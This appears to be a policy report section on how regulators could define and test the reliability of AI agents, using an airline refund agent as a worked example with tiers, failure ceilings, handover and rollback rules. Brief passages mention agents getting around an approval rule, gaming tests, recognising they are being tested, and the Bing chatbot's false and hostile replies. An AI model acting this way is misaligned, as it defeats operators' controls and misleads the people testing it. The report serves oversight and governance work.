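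Singapore's guidance comes closest to what an operator needs. Its January 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI advises companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions, and to require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends testing whether agents complete whole tasks correctly, follow policy and use their tools properly, then releasing them gradually and monitoring them. An airline that followed this advice would avoid many of the failures that an accuracy declaration does not reveal. But the framework is voluntary and sets no thresholds, so two companies could follow it and still publish figures that are not comparable.

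## Which reliability concepts regulators would need

Reliability figures are comparable only if everyone who publishes them measures the same thing under the same conditions. A regulator that wanted comparable figures would first have to define what companies must measure. Aviation, carmaking and the process industries already have versions of most of the concepts a regulator would need, and researchers have asked the US government to adapt those concepts to AI agents.

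### A proposal to the US standards body

On 9 March 2026, Rabanser and four colleagues answered NIST's questions about the security of agents. The questions covered attacks, planted backdoors, and damage by models that nobody has tampered with. The Princeton University response focused on the last of these. An agent that enforces a refund policy only on some attempts is a security vulnerability even without an attacker. New York City's official chatbot, for example, gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

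The proposed test protocol follows the team's own experiments. Testers would repeat runs, reword requests, inject faults and compare the agent's stated confidence with its results. They would also check each agent against rules written for its deployment.

The researchers asked NIST to standardise this protocol, check the quality of benchmarks and publish guidance on how reliable agents need to be for each kind of use. NIST had already warned, when it announced its agent initiative, that a lack of confidence in agents' reliability could hold back their adoption.

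The protocol contains no pass marks, so a regulator would have to add the thresholds and the sample sizes.

### Assisting a person and acting unattended

Researchers at Princeton University also distinguish *augmentation*, in which a person approves the agent's output before it takes effect, from *automation*, in which the output is the final action. Moderate reliability may be enough for an assistant. The researchers estimate that agents acting unattended in critical infrastructure, or where public safety is at stake, will need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and they add that no agent came close to that level.

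This estimate comes without a calculation and treats all failures alike. Its lower end allows 100 times as many failures as its upper end. It is a reasonable indication of the scale of the problem but too loose for a legal limit.

A law would also need a way to tell which agents really act unattended, because a company can appoint a reviewer who approves everything. Hsu and colleagues propose five tiers of autonomy in their draft for banks.

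| Tier | What the agent does | What happens when it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests only | A person is already doing the work |
| T1 | Carries out single actions that a person requests | The person takes over |
| T2 | Carries out a whole task, but a person approves every important action | The person takes over |
| T3 | Handles the task alone and asks for help when unsure | A person takes over after a handover |
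| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval | The system moves to a tested safe state |

The approval log can be used to help decide the tier. If reviewers routinely accept proposals without properly checking them, an agent that is officially at T2 belongs at T3. Testers can check for this by adding harmless but wrong proposals to the queue, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. An agent at T4 with a good safe state may be safer than one at T3 whose supervisor has stopped paying attention.

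### Declared operating conditions

A reliability figure holds only for certain tasks, tools, permissions and users, and a rule could require developers to declare them. Makers of automated cars call the equivalent conditions the *operational design domain*, which includes the roads and weather a car can handle.

Hsu and colleagues would attach the declaration to a deployment, meaning one configuration of model, scaffold, tools and access rights with a named owner, because the same product is much riskier with access to live accounts than with read-only access to test data. Testers can check a declaration by sending requests that fall just outside it and seeing whether the agent stops. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends equally narrow certificates, so that permission to compare products does not include permission to pay for them.

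Narrow declarations are hard to write for general-purpose agents, and companies would need many of them. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses in finance alone, and the bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents. For such companies, Hsu and colleagues propose a declaration for the shared platform, stating what no agent built on it can do, which a single counterexample would disprove. But a platform declaration covers only containment, so customers couldn't use it to judge whether a particular agent does its job well.

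### Consistency over repeated runs

A consistency rule would set a number of runs, k, and a minimum for pass^k, the share of requests on which all k runs succeed. Outcome consistency would be a poor legal measure because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score.

Flight software has to behave identically every time, but current agents can't meet that standard. Rabanser and colleagues saw runs differ even with random sampling turned off, which they attribute to causes such as hardware rounding and changing load on the provider's servers. A regulator can reasonably require that two customers in the same position get the same result, but not that the agent take the same steps to reach it.

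### Failure ceilings that tighten with severity

Process plants use a system of limits that depend on how much harm a failure would do. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as an emergency shutdown that closes a valve before a tank overflows. Each safety function gets a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. The software company itemis lists the bands as follows.

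| Level | Rarely needed functions: chance of failing when needed | Functions in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

To choose a level, engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without the safety function and decide how often they could tolerate it. Suppose a tank would overflow once in 10 years without its shutdown, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. Worse accidents need a higher level because their tolerable rate is lower.

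A rule for agents could set a limit for each class of harm in the same way, but the standard's numbers would not carry over directly because, according to itemis, they apply to random hardware failures. Engineers can't usefully put a probability on mistakes in the specification or the software, so the standard also sets requirements for how companies develop systems at each level. Agents have both kinds of failure. Testers can count agent B's random failures much as they would a valve's, but counting failures won't reveal a missing requirement.

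A SIL also applies to the safety function rather than the whole plant. For an agent, the strictest failure limits should therefore apply to guards such as the airline's approval rule rather than to the language model.

### A limit on task length

Regulators could let an agent work unattended only on tasks short enough that it succeeds at a specified rate. Engineers already state the reliability of flight computers for a mission of a given length. Microsoft set a cruder limit in 2023. Rabanser and colleagues recount that the company capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after the chatbot made false claims and sometimes gave hostile replies in long ones.

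Regulators would have the most trouble with this concept, because a 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve and software horizons don't carry over to other work. They could more easily enforce a cap on the actions, time or money an agent may use before a person checks its work. Hsu and colleagues include such caps in their list of 55 controls.

### Confidence and the duty to hand over

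Some automated cars ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. A similar duty would require agents to pass a request to a person when they are likely to fail. Testers would measure how many of the requests an agent would otherwise fail are handed over in time, and how many requests it hands over needlessly. Hsu and colleagues would also measure how long a person takes to gain proper control and what the agent does in the meantime. Pan and colleagues would count a justified handover as reliable behaviour, so developers would have no reason to discourage justified handovers.

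The main obstacle is that agents are still poor at recognising their own failures, so relying only on their stated confidence would miss many of them. Fixed triggers for involving a human are safer, as in an example from Rabanser and colleagues where every refund above $500 goes to a supervisor, however confident the agent is.

### Reversibility and rollback

A rule on reversibility would sort an agent's actions by how hard they are to undo. Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes, from reading records to moving money and creating further agents. Some actions in finance can already be undone. A bank can lift a hold on a customer's card, and some trades have a cancellation window. If reversibility were the only concern, an unattended agent that can only read would be less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click.

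Researchers at Princeton University consider rollback especially important when no person checks an agent's actions in advance. An operator can measure it with a drill in which testers make wrong changes and time how long staff take to reverse them. The drill should use realistic delays, because some mistakes become harder to reverse with time.

### Testing again after a change

A rule would have to specify which changes invalidate an agent's reliability figures. Hsu and colleagues include a new use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of an important safeguard, and any change to the model or scaffold that could alter the tested behaviour. Smaller changes might need only a partial retest. In their worked examples, the figures expire after a month even if nothing changes. Aviation and carmaking similarly review the safety case before a change goes ahead.

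A provider may update a model without telling the companies that rent it. A regulator could require providers to announce updates and keep old versions available long enough for customers to test the new one. But if customers had to repeat every test after every small change, they might put off security fixes, so the rule should let them install urgent fixes before retesting.

### Incident reports

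Aviation has a system for anonymous incident reports, and Princeton University recommends one for AI agents. Each report would have a code for the type of failure, such as inconsistency or unpredictability, so that companies could learn from each other's mistakes.

The reports should also state how much work the agent did, because Pan and colleagues show that counts alone can be misleading. Companies testing driverless cars in California had to report each time a car left autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, the data contain 224 such events for Waymo and 58 for Zoox. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 events per 1,000 miles, about a seventh of Zoox's rate of 0.593.

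Regulators would also have to define an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The guidance also covers notifying the government and sharing information publicly, and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. An airline agent that got around the approval rule would fit the definition, but one that misread a fare probably wouldn't, so a reliability regulator would need a broader one.

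### A draft requirement for the airline agent

The table below turns these concepts into a requirement for the airline's agent. All the numbers are illustrative. The test requests come from the airline's past requests, and the sample sizes allow for chance variation at roughly 95% confidence.

| Concept | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Changes and refunds up to $500 on individual bookings, with named versions of the model, prompt and tools | 300 requests from outside these limits, all handed over without a change |
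| Consistency | All five runs succeed on at least 85% of the requests that the agent should settle | Five runs on each of 600 requests, with all five succeeding on at least 530 |
| Mistakes that staff can correct | Fewer than 1 in 100 requests | At most 25 in 3,700 requests |
| Mistakes that cost a passenger a seat | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests | None in the same 3,700 |
| Wrong cancellation of a group booking | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests | No attempt in the same 3,700, and 370 attempts by testers, all blocked by the booking software |
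| Task length | The agent stops after 40 actions and succeeds on at least 95% of requests that need 30 to 40 | At most 8 failures in 300 such requests |
| Handover | The agent hands over at least 80% of the requests it would get wrong, and at most 10% of all requests | At least 88 of 100 errors handed over; testers let the agent continue in a copy of the database to see whether it would have failed |
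| Rollback | Staff can reverse any permitted change within an hour of finding the mistake | 300 planted mistakes, all reversed in time |
| Testing after changes | A new model repeats every test; a new prompt, tool or fare rule repeats the tests it affects | Signed record of versions and test dates |
| Incident reports | Monthly failures by type and severity, with the number of requests handled | Staff check 1,000 random requests a month for failures that nobody reported |

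The group-booking limit of one wrong cancellation in 100,000 requests can be checked without 300,000 test runs. The 3,700 requests show that the agent attempts a wrong cancellation less than once in 1,000 requests, and the 370 blocked attempts show that the booking software lets through fewer than one in 100 such attempts. Multiplied together, these rates meet the limit, as long as the software blocks the agent's own attempts as well as it blocks the testers'.

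Under the consistency requirement, an unnecessary handover counts as a failure, because customers with the same request should get the same service. Without this rule, the requirement would add almost nothing, because the 1% limit on mistakes already keeps the share of requests that fail at least once in five runs to about 5%.

Current agents would probably fail the handover requirement if they relied on their stated confidence. Suppose the agent would get 5% of requests wrong. To hand over 80% of those while handing over no more than 10% of all requests, it would typically need a discrimination score of about 0.87. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on τ-bench's airline tasks. The airline could add fixed triggers, narrow the operating conditions or accept more handovers.

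The tests need about 6,700 agent runs. If each run takes five minutes, 100 copies of the agent could finish them in about six hours. Preparing the 4,300 different requests would take more than 700 hours of work if an employee needs ten minutes to work out the correct result for each.

### Certification, process duties and liability

Under this draft, the airline could not release the agent until it passed. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a web page by the Princeton team, recommends such certification for agents, as in aviation. Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of evidence: the company describes its agent, tests the agent itself, or has an independent assessor test it. The overall level is that of the part with the weakest evidence. An independent test of the agent's permissions doesn't raise the overall level if nobody has checked whether staff really review the agent's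 work.

Certification is the only approach that gives a buyer test results before an agent harms customers. But it depends on tests that cover the failures that will occur, and agents change quickly enough for certificates to go out of date.

Process duties are more flexible. They require a company to assess risks, keep records and assign responsibility, but don't set a failure rate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, works this way. Regulators can apply such duties to agents nobody has thought of yet. In a good review process, reviewers may also find a missing requirement that no failure count would reveal. Hsu and colleagues object that a company can follow these frameworks without anyone learning how reliable its agent is.

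A regulator can also prescribe safeguards directly. In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator and its industry partners published a model in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. These checks would stop the airline's agent from refunding $5,000, but not from refunding $300 when the correct amount was $200.

Liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the company and makes it pay for the harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

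The tribunal didn't need to know the chatbot's success rate or decide how many errors were acceptable, which is a great advantage when regulators know little about a technology. But liability only influences a company if the people it harms make claims. If only one wronged customer in ten does, the airline pays for a tenth of the damage and has too little reason to prevent the rest.

Insurance would spread the cost of rare, expensive failures, and insurers could offer lower premiums for safer agents. To set premiums, insurers would need to know how often agents fail and how much work the agents do. Incident reports that include how much work the agents did would therefore help even a government that wants to rely on liability.

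For the airline, combining the approaches makes sense. Certification is worth its cost for group cancellations and leaks, because nobody can undo them. For a wrong flight that costs $50 to correct, published failure rates and a simple right to compensation are probably enough. Process duties cover failures that nobody has written a test for yet.

### Objections to numerical rules

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers may learn to pass the tests without making their agents more reliable. An agent could meet almost any failure ceiling by handing every difficult request to staff, so the draft also limits handovers. Assessors can make gaming harder by keeping the test requests secret and replacing them regularly, or by generating new versions for each test. Agents may still recognise that they are being tested, which Hsu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The monthly check of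 real requests is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on a staged test.

Even honestly reported figures can create false confidence. An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues something its users don't want, and a company might treat a pass as permission to stop supervising the agent. A certificate should therefore state what the tests did not cover and when it expires. In Hsu and colleagues' sample claims, the list of exclusions is longer than the claim. Such a list helps careful buyers, but others will check only whether the agent passed.

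Thresholds are also partly arbitrary, as speed limits are. No calculation proves that one lost seat in 1,000 requests is acceptable and one in 900 is not. But without a public threshold, each provider would choose its own in private. A regulator can at least explain its choice. For example, it could measure how often the airline's staff make the same mistake and require the agent to do no worse.

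If regulators made every firm that uses an agent do all the testing itself, they would favour large companies. A small travel agency can't spend 700 hours preparing test requests, but a provider with 100 similar customers could do it for about seven hours' work per customer. Each agency would still need a short test with its own tools and permissions. Hsu and colleagues would also let companies describe low-risk agents themselves and reserve independent testing for the risky ones.

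The most serious objection to basing legal requirements on agent benchmarks is that the benchmarks contain too many errors. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, almost every agent's predictability and safety scores improved. Some agents had seemed overconfident only because the answer key was wrong. For this reason, Princeton University asked NIST to address benchmark quality.

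The law should therefore prescribe a method of testing, not a score on a particular benchmark. Even then, if 1% of the airline's 3,700 test requests had the wrong expected result, a perfect agent would appear to fail 37 of them and exceed the limit of 25. Reviewers would have to check every recorded failure by hand, which is manageable because there would be few. They would also have to check a sample of the passes, but a small sample could easily miss the rare cases in which the agent did serious harm and the test recorded a success.
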